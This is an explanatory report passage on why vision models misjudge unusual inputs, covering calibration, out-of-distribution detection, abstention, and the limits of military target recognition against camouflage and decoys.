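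The correct count often seems to be present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features produced by the image-processing part of vision-language models, and it counted legs correctly 95.26% of the time. The error therefore probably arises later, when the language model turns those features into an answer. Alzahrani and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that two models gave the parts to be counted 20% and 35% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. But artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings for each. Too little attention to the parts being counted therefore explains at most a small part of the problem.

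Warning the models helped only slightly. Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some pictures had unrealistic counts and that they should count only what was visible, which added 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found that showing models examples of five-legged pumas did not help, and that some models' responses questioned whether the examples were valid.

Training on unusual counts had a larger but narrow effect. Alam trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Both models' scores on the altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. Gains on logos, flags and game boards were smaller and less consistent.

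### What has improved since 2025

The 17.05% average is for models that were current in early 2025. Newer models do better, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered familiar subjects, four topics | GPT-4.1: 9.9 | GPT-5.2: 20.2 |
| Altered familiar subjects, four topics | Claude Sonnet 4: 6.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.9 |
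| VIA-Bench, visual anomalies | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 40.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 43.5 |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, questions with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 66.9 |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, questions with images | GPT-5: 37.8 | GPT-5.5: 58.7 |

The scores on altered familiar subjects come from Alam's study, which used Vo and colleagues' original pictures. GPT-5.2 was right about twice as often as GPT-4.1 but still failed on four pictures in five. Its score on the animals was 4.6%, which rose to 39.9% when Alam flipped the pictures and reworded the question. Molmo2-8B, a small open model, had the highest overall score, 27.8%. Vo and colleagues had already found that an earlier Molmo model, trained specifically to count, did better than the leading chat models. Training on the relevant skill may therefore help more on this task than improving general ability.

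Alam limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which left little room for reasoning. In Vo and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of the questions, but accuracy was lower when the reasoning ran longer still. The scores in the table may therefore understate what these models can do with a higher token limit. They also don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

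In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on multiple-choice questions about illusions and strange pictures, such as a hand with six fingers. People answered 87.5% of the anomaly questions correctly, about twice the share for Gemini 3 Pro. Random guessing would give 28.5%. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step changed its anomaly score by less than one point.

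The anomaly questions are a better guide than the test's overall average, which was 69.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, because they are harder to answer without seeing the pictures. A text-only model got only 2.9% of them right, compared with 88% of the questions about apparent motion.

The largest gains are on *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, July 2026). Students on a graduate AI course were asked to write questions that people find easy but leading models of October 2025 got wrong. After checking, 235 questions remained, of which about 43 combined an image with text and required a written answer. Every model answered each of these four times with its reasoning mode on.

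Part of the improvement comes from the students keeping questions that the models of that time had failed. Those models were bound to score badly, while later models might fail on different questions. Some of the progress is probably real, because scores also rose among models released after the students wrote the questions, from 50.0% for GPT-5.2 to 58.7% for GPT-5.5. But with so few questions, each score has a standard error of six or seven points, so this rise could be due to chance.

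Many of the questions test spatial reasoning or counting ordinary objects, so the scores do not only reflect how well models handle abnormal images. The researchers also did not measure how well people do. Counting objects in pictures remained hard for the models, with a best score of 57% on 21 questions.

CounterCount includes some of the newest models with published results on altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on its ordinary pictures, the highest of the 16 models, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the highest score on altered pictures, at 64.6%. These figures are not comparable with those on Vo and colleagues' pictures, because the models in CounterCount chose from four possible answers and the pictures showed different subjects.

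Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for these tests. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not try this with the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so both might do better in normal use.

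## Why models stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

A truck detector often reports high confidence when shown an overturned truck. Low confidence would be more useful, because a person could then check the picture. The high confidence comes partly from the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, and partly from ordinary training, which never requires a classifier to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

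### Preference among known classes

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(class i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

Suppose a classifier scores a picture 6 for "truck", 2 for "bus" and 1 for "shed". Raising e to each score gives about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of "truck" is 403.4/413.5, or 97.6%. If every score doubles, to 12, 4 and 2, the probability rises to 99.96%, although the classifier has learned nothing more about the picture. Training favours the larger scores because they reduce the loss on a correctly labelled truck from 0.025 to 0.0004.

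Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 also give "truck" 97.6%, even if such low scores mean that the picture fits none of the classes. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so this classifier divides them among trucks, buses and sheds even when the picture shows a dog. Softmax therefore measures how high one known class scores relative to the others, not how familiar the picture is.

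A classifier's confidence is low when a picture scores about the same for every class, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that unfamiliar pictures score this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Likewise, a classifier that uses upright pose as a shortcut for recognizing trucks can confidently label an overturned truck "shed".

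### Far from the training data

Many image networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks assign almost 100% confidence to their predictions on extreme inputs. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the pixel values. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a larger and larger number eventually moves the picture into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows steadily, so the confidence that softmax computes from the scores approaches 100%.

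The result holds for almost any starting picture, under three conditions. The network must be built entirely from piecewise linear parts, which excludes the transformers in many current vision models. No region may contain two classes whose scores respond identically to every pixel, a condition that ordinary networks almost certainly meet. Pixel values must also be able to grow without limit, but in real images they are bounded.

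Hein and colleagues therefore tested valid images too. They scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

A photograph of an overturned truck does not have extreme pixel values, so the theorem has little bearing on it. The network's confidence on ordinary pictures from other datasets is more relevant. It averaged 94.9% on CIFAR-10's own test pictures, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never learned. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar pictures but stayed far above 10%, the score each class would get if the network rated all ten equally likely.

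The researchers then trained a network to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise adjusted to maximize the network's confidence. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, both very unlike the training data, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are more similar. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall.

### Calibration when the inputs change

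The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each group:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 92% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 50% of the time. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of answers, which here is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.4 percentage points. A small share of answers hardly affects this total. If 1% of answers were as badly calibrated as those in a US Air Force test, where accuracy was about 25% at 90% confidence, they would add at most 0.65 points.

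*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had become worse as networks became more accurate. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one number chosen on held-out images. For example, dividing scores of 12, 4 and 2 by two gives 6, 2 and 1, which lowers the confidence from 99.96% to 97.6%. Accuracy doesn't change because the highest-scoring class stays the same.

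This correction depends on the held-out images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, each at five strengths. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for the median distortion and for one worse than three quarters of the others.

| Dataset | Method | Median distortion | Upper-quartile distortion |
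|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten networks averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | No correction | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ten networks averaged | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but less as the distortions grew stronger. Averaging the answers of several networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the gain. Averaging probably helps because the answers of separately trained networks differ more on distorted pictures, which lowers the average confidence.

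Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older ImageNet networks with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary test pictures. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was 86.2% accurate and had a calibration error of 9.4 points. On the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

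The newer networks' calibration error fell because unfamiliar pictures raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the networks' underconfidence. It does not show that they were better at assessing the new pictures. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures to 1.6 points, but under the strongest distortions it left EVA, another of the newer networks, 3.4 points worse calibrated than with no correction. The newer networks' advantage also depended on the training data. After Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on skin images, calibration error once again rose along with the error rate.

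Vision-language models are fairly well calibrated on average, but less so on specialised content. *M-PFT* (2026) gives an average calibration error of 3.9 points for zero-shot classification on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and artworks. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot error was 1.6 points on a set of everyday objects, 6.6 on aircraft types and 9.1 on satellite images.

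A classifier's tilt towards common classes also affects its confidence. In the earlier example with classes split 99 to 1, the classifier would be 83% confident in an answer that is right only 5% of the time at a site where both classes are equally common. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also describes classifiers as overconfident about common ("head") classes when the class mix in use differs from that in training. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) tracks the resulting mistakes with a "false head rate", the share of pictures from rare ("tail") classes that a classifier assigns to head classes.

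### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Since confidence is unreliable, many developers add a separate check called out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each picture a familiarity score and rejects those that score below a threshold. Testers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test pictures pass.

The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence. With a threshold of 90%, for example, the system accepts the picture that gets 97.6% for "truck" and rejects one that gets 70%. This score needs no further training, but it has all the weaknesses of softmax.

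An energy score keeps the information about the overall level of the scores that softmax discards:

energy = −log[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

Lower energy means a more familiar picture. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the same 97.6% confidence as scores of −4, −8 and −9, but the first set has an energy of −6.0 and the second has an energy of 4.0. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a network's confidence was 100% on a familiar picture and 99% on a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.2 and −7.1, so a threshold between these values would separate the two pictures.

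A third kind of detector uses the features that the network computes before its last layer. The developer stores the average features of each training class, and the detector measures how far a new picture is from the nearest average. One such measure, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If features vary independently, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10. Another version of the detector measures the distance to the nearest training pictures instead of the class averages.

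The last approach is to train a model on normal images alone, which suits factories that have thousands of pictures of sound products and few of defects. *A Survey of Visual Sensory Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes several versions. In one, a network learns to rebuild normal pictures, so a scratch shows up as a difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. Another stores the features of normal pictures for comparison. In a third, a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" network's outputs on normal pictures only, so a difference between their outputs indicates a defect. These methods can mark the strange part of an object without any examples of defects, but they don't name the object. They are also harder to apply to roadside trucks, whose normal pictures vary far more than those of a single product.

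A model that describes normal pictures more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a statistical model of ImageNet features fit the data less well, it detected unfamiliar pictures better. They argue that a picture's probability among familiar images is not enough to determine whether the picture is more probable under some other source.

### Inputs far from training and close to it

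Benchmarks divide unfamiliar pictures into "near" ones, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a CLIP-based detector that also compares pictures with texts describing things outside the known classes. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

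| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | Unfamiliar pictures accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 18.17 | 96.74 |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 60.90 | 84.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.01 | 99.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 60.10 | 84.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 37.26 | 91.81 |

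Detecting far inputs is nearly a solved problem on the smaller datasets, but the detector accepts between a third and two thirds of near inputs as familiar. Part of this difference is by design for ImageNet. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers sorted ImageNet's unfamiliar datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect. The near and far groups for CIFAR are based on resemblance instead, and they show the same pattern.

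Results also vary greatly between detectors. One distance-based method in *BootOOD* (2025) had an AUROC of 66.5% on far inputs for CIFAR-100 and 46.7% on near ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues found that detectors using confidence, energy and two similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average across 14 ImageNet networks.

They argue that a classifier may never learn the features a detector needs. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Larger models trained on more data learn more features, which helps. But even for the largest model they tested, a classifier trained on both ImageNet and a set of similar pictures could not fully separate the two, leaving an error of more than five points. Good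 results on far inputs show that features often do carry the necessary information, so the argument is strongest for near inputs, which include most of the objects that someone might mistake for a truck.

### A rare truck among the rejects

An overturned box truck looks unfamiliar but belongs to a known class, so a vision system should accept it and label it "box truck". If the truck looks enough like a shed, the system accepts it but mislabels it. If it looks like nothing in the training data, the system rejects it along with cows, lens flare and other irrelevant inputs.

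Suppose 10,000 roadside pictures include 9,800 of ordinary trucks, 100 of overturned trucks and 100 of other things. The detector accepts 95% of the ordinary trucks and 60% of each of the other two groups, so it rejects 490 ordinary trucks, 40 overturned trucks and 40 other things. A person would have to check about 14 rejected pictures for each overturned truck they found. The other 60 overturned trucks would pass, many of them with a wrong label. A stricter threshold would let fewer through but send more ordinary trucks for checking.

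Rare classes cause a similar problem. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) notes that detectors trained on long-tailed data often reject pictures of rare classes as unfamiliar and accept unfamiliar pictures as members of common classes. The truck detector might therefore reject a mobile crane and accept a combine harvester as a box truck.

Standard benchmarks mostly miss this problem because their unfamiliar pictures come from new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a test in which detectors must also accept altered pictures of known classes, and every method tested had serious difficulty. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks and measures detection separately for familiar pictures that the network labels correctly and those it mislabels. The same split applied to overturned trucks would show whether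 a detector rejects only the trucks that the classifier mislabels or also those it labels correctly.

Training on examples of unfamiliar pictures can make matters worse. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than ten points. They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

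Recognizing objects in unusual poses partly conflicts with using a classifier's confidence to detect those poses. An ideal classifier would be equally confident about a truck in any pose, so its confidence couldn't be used to tell whether the pose was unusual.

### The cost of not answering

A selective classifier is a system that can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and is meant to raise accuracy. The table shows how accuracy changes as an example classifier, which gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right when it answers them all, answers more of the pictures, starting with those it is most confident about.

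| Share answered (%) | Accuracy on answered pictures (%) | Best possible accuracy (%) | Errors avoided | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.0 | 100 | 190 | 310 |
| 70 | 94.3 | 100 | 160 | 140 |
| 90 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy–coverage curve plots the second column against the first. Going from 70% to 50% coverage avoids 30 more errors but withholds 170 more correct answers, which someone else then has to supply. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a formula for the best possible accuracy. An ideal system would answer all the pictures it gets right before any it gets wrong, so its accuracy would be 100% up to 80% coverage, and 80% divided by coverage after that.

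Confident errors reduce accuracy at the high confidence thresholds that a cautious user relies on. Suppose 50 pictures of overturned trucks are added to the 1,000, and the classifier labels each one a shed with very high confidence. The threshold that gave 490 right answers out of 500, or 98%, now gives 490 out of 550, or 89%. Raising the threshold further would remove correct answers before it removed these errors.

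Better calibration helps little, because only the ranking of the pictures by confidence matters. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but left the distance from the ideal curve almost unchanged, while averaging several networks reduced that distance. The distance grew when they distorted CIFAR-10 pictures more strongly and when they tested a cancer-detection model on images from a different hospital.

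More recent scores are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested a CLIP model on ImageNet alone and on ImageNet mixed with six altered or harder sets, including ObjectNet. Averaged over all levels of coverage and all seven tests, the error rate was 8.4% with confidence as the score. It fell to 5.7% with the gap between the two highest class scores, and to 5.0% when they also compared each picture's features with those of training pictures that the model had got right and wrong. The energy score may help to detect new classes, but here its error rate was 21.5%, and on most of the tests it did worse than choosing at random which pictures to answer.

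On a scale where 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one, the best score was 0.19, both on ImageNet alone and on ImageNet mixed with ObjectNet. Declining to answer can therefore work well for household objects at odd angles, at least for a model whose training data probably contains many such pictures.

A threshold chosen on one set of inputs may fail on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier on the features of video-language models to judge whether a video had shown enough to answer a question. Its calibration error was 10 to 14 points on familiar data and 81 points on an outside benchmark, where the original threshold gave 13.8% accuracy. A threshold chosen on the new data gave 86.8%. But reversing every answer from the original threshold would have given 86.2%, so the improvement is little evidence that the classifier's underlying score still worked.

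Average guarantees can also hide failures on rare classes. Some medical systems decline difficult cases and, for the rest, give a set of possible diagnoses that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If a disease makes up 1% of the cases, the system can meet this target while missing that disease every time. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) therefore makes it easier for a class to enter the set if the system did badly on that class in validation or had too few examples of it to judge. The same rule would help with the mobile crane, but not with the overturned box truck, because its class has thousands of examples.

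## Why the gap is wider in war

The developer of the imaginary truck detector can fill many gaps by taking more pictures. Armed forces often can't, because they need pictures of another country's equipment in conditions that exist only in battle. The opponent also has a reason to make that equipment look different from the pictures they do have. If a system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the error may contribute to the passengers' deaths.

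### Few pictures, from few viewpoints

Makers of driverless cars who lack pictures of pedestrians at dusk can take more, but hardly anyone outside the Chinese and Russian armed forces can photograph one of their surface-to-air missiles from all sides. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), an article on the news site Defense One, draws this contrast in its account of a recognition program that failed when the viewing angle changed. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy pilot, attributes such failures to training sets with too many images from one kind of sensor or viewpoint and too few from others. An army may have many satellite and drone pictures of a launcher from above but very few from the ground, because it didn't need ground-level pictures in earlier operations. A drone flying low towards the launcher captures the cab and wheels, which the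 overhead pictures don't show.

Radar images are scarcer still. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes recorded along a flight path, and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that these images cost considerably more to collect than ordinary photographs and usually need an expert to label them. The classic public benchmark for vehicles, MSTAR, dates from 1995 and has 14,557 images of ten types. Recent methods score so well on it that their results barely differ. A Chinese dataset from 2026 has 194,324 images, but of only 40 types. Armed forces may have larger collections that they do not publish.

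A viewpoint missing from the training data also does more harm with radar. A small change in the radar's viewing angle can change which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, so two images of the same tank may look less alike than images of two different tanks. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the angle, the sensor or the vehicle's configuration changes.

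### Battle conditions, secrecy and change

Peacetime pictures show few vehicles that are burning, damaged or half hidden by rubble. If smoke, damage and partial cover each appeared independently in 0.1% of peacetime pictures and 20% of battlefield ones, all three would occur together in one peacetime picture in a billion, but in one battlefield picture in 125. These figures are illustrative. In a real battle the three conditions would coincide more often than if they were independent, which would make the difference larger.

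Thermal cameras add further variation. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), a US Army laboratory's overview of the field, explains that the same vehicle looks different in infrared by day and by night, in different seasons, and depending on whether it is parked, moving, firing or wet from rain. A developer building a system to recognise tanks would need images of every variant of every enemy tank, in every pose, against every relevant background. Nobody can collect all of these, so someone has to choose a sample. Army evaluators and the companies that build the systems usually argue about whether it is representative.

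Practice targets fill only some of these gaps. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Western developers work with satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets. A mock-up can reproduce a launcher's shape, but it probably lacks the mud, dents and missing panels of one that has spent months at the front. Wrecks cause a different problem, because a detector that correctly labels a burnt-out truck as a truck may send a drone to attack something that another drone has already destroyed.

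Secrecy keeps some existing images from researchers who could use them. When Ratches was writing, the US military typically classified its infrared images and the technical details of the cameras. Universities with foreign students could not get this material, so researchers developed their methods on civilian vehicles on American highways. The army partly addressed this by releasing more than 300 gigabytes of unclassified images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people, but Ratches points out that this was one dataset for one scenario.

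Data can also be split within a single army. Ukrainian footage is often scattered across the databases of different units. A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that the images can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. If ten units each have six pictures of a rare launcher, a developer may get only one unit's six. Those six are more likely than the full 60 to share features by chance.

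Even a complete collection of training data goes out of date during a war. *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, from CEPA, a think tank on European security, reports that the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks. A new weapon can open several gaps at once, because a model that tracks a small drone in daylight at 200 metres needs separate training to track it by its heat at night, or to detect a larger drone far away. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that drones with such models still depend on operators to modify and retrain the models for new settings.

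### Opponents who change their appearance

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes began to appear on social media. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, in particular the American-made Hornet, which uses AI to help with targeting at the end of its flight. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. People can still see a striped truck, but the stripes make it an abnormal input for a vision system.

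Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin describes the painted trucks as "out of distribution", or unlike the classifier's training images (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the opponent can then change the paint. Experts cited in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026) also expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. Swirling patterns had already appeared alongside the stripes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

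In war, an opponent who learns which kinds of input a detector often gets wrong can present them more often, which shifts the deployment distribution toward the detector's errors. On a road, the share of overturned trucks doesn't depend on how well a detector recognises them.

How quickly each side adapts matters as much as the quality of the model. Suppose an army repaints all its trucks every 30 days, and the detector's accuracy is 20% on a new pattern and 95% after retraining. If the developer takes 20 days to collect pictures and retrain, average accuracy is (20 × 20% + 10 × 95%)/30, or 45%. If the developer takes four days, the average is 85%.

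In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground, which may cause false alarms rather than missed targets. Decoys also work against radar operators and air-defence crews. AP's *Operation False Target* (2024) describes a Russian plan to send decoy drones along with armed ones, though the report is not about image recognition.

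Improvised armour changes a vehicle's appearance even if nobody intends to fool a classifier. Metal cages appeared on Russian tanks shortly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The War Zone's *Bizarre Turtle Tank Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes a later version in which a shell covers most of the vehicle, including many of the features that identify it as a tank. Crews have since built variants that observers call porcupine, hedgehog and dandelion tanks. Euromaidan Press' *Russian soldier proudly shows off his tank’s drone defense* (2026) cites an expert who called tubes of decorative plant clay useless as armour, but even these additions give the tank a shape that the training data may lack.

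There is little direct evidence that the striped paint works. One Russian blogger doubted that it would affect modern algorithms, and a Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, that it would not prevent strikes. Even if Kolesnyk is right, the software may still fail to recognise striped trucks, because a human operator can guide a drone to a truck that the software misses. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), points out that paint offers little protection if a drone relies mainly on a heat camera.

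Ordinary camouflage may matter more. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are still camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, not a controlled test, but a company that sells such drones has little reason to understate their performance.

Retraining can also create new errors. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on a new pattern may flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. The stripes would then be a shortcut, like the field behind the tractor. An opponent could exploit this by repainting its own trucks plain green, leaving civilian vehicles as the only striped ones on the road.

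### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on tanks in their usual form and 20% of the time on tanks under metal shells. If a share q of the tanks have shells, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − q) × 95% + q × 20%.

When 1% of the tanks have shells, the detector's accuracy is about 94%. If the opponent fits shells to half of them, accuracy falls to 57.5%, even though the detector recognises tanks with and without shells as well as it did before. If every tank has a shell, accuracy is 20%, the detector's worst-group accuracy.

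A developer who compares models by their average accuracy on old data may therefore choose the wrong one. Suppose retraining raises accuracy on tanks with shells to 80% but lowers it on ordinary tanks to 93%. On a test set where 1% of the tanks have shells, the retrained detector scores 92.9%, which is 1.4 points lower than the original. Once more than about 3% of the tanks have shells, the retrained detector is more accurate. When half of them do, it scores 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the original.

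An opponent can't always push accuracy down to the worst case. Paint is cheap, but metal shells take material and labour, and no army can convert all its vehicles at once. The opponent also has to find out which forms the detector misses, usually without access to the model. It can watch which vehicles survive, but a truck may survive because of its paint, because of jamming, or because no drone flew over it. However, accuracy could be below 20% on a form that nobody tested.

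### The cost of false alarms

A detector that searches for rare targets can give mostly false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose a region has 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It gives 95 true alarms and 0.02 × 99,900, or 1,998, false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms are right. Its accuracy over all vehicles is still 98%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never gave an alarm would be 99.9% accurate but find no launchers.

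For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 of the other vehicles, a twentyfold improvement. The developer could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the detector would then miss more launchers, probably starting with damaged or disguised ones, which tend to get lower scores. Disguises also worsen the ratio of true to false alarms. If half the launchers are disguised so that the detector finds them only 20% of the time, it gives about 58 true alarms and the same 1,998 false ones.

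The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system is used. If the detector only alerts a person, false alarms mainly waste time. At one minute per alarm, checking all 2,093 would take about 35 hours. Ratches identifies false alarms as the main problem with military recognition in real surroundings, and notes that they can be so frequent in ground combat that operators switch the system off. Firing at a false target can also reveal the shooter's position and draw return fire. If a weapon attacks without a person's approval, each of the 1,998 false alarms could lead to an attack on a vehicle that is not a launcher.

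Missed launchers are also dangerous, because they can keep firing. A commander who fears an attack within minutes may accept many more false alarms than one choosing targets for the following week. Commanders cannot decide how many false alarms to accept from a single accuracy figure, because it gives false alarms and missed launchers the same weight.

### People whom the law protects

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A surrendering soldier usually wears the same uniform as a fighting one and differs only in posture and context, such as raised hands, a white cloth or a rifle on the ground. If the training data label both as "soldier", surrender is a rare case inside a common class, and training does not push the detector to distinguish the two. A developer can add a "surrendering" class, but it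 would probably have very few examples.

A person detector may have learned to recognize people by an upright outline with two legs. A wheelchair adds wheels and a metal frame, so the system could miss the person using it or report a small vehicle. Military drones mostly film soldiers and equipment, so their footage probably shows few wheelchair users, even though disabled people often find it hardest to leave a war zone.

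There appear to be no published counts of either group in military training data, but available descriptions suggest that the data come mostly from attacks. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the videos Ukraine shares with allies show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and evasive moves such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving. A drone crew has little reason to keep and label footage of a person it decided not to attack.

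A large set of frames can also show very few separate events. If one frame in 100,000 shows a surrender, a million frames will include ten such frames on average. At 25 frames per second, all ten could come from less than half a second of a single video. Testing a detector also requires many separate events. To show with 95% confidence that it misjudges fewer than 1% of surrenders, a tester must run it on about 300 separate surrenders without an error. Actors could stage them, but staged surrenders would lack many of the conditions that make real ones hard to recognise.

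Judging what a person intends is harder than finding the person. In 2011, Ratches listed this judgment among the hardest tasks for military recognition, because soldiers in recent wars had to decide whether someone they had detected was hostile. A single image may not show whether a man lying beside a rifle is wounded, asleep or taking aim.

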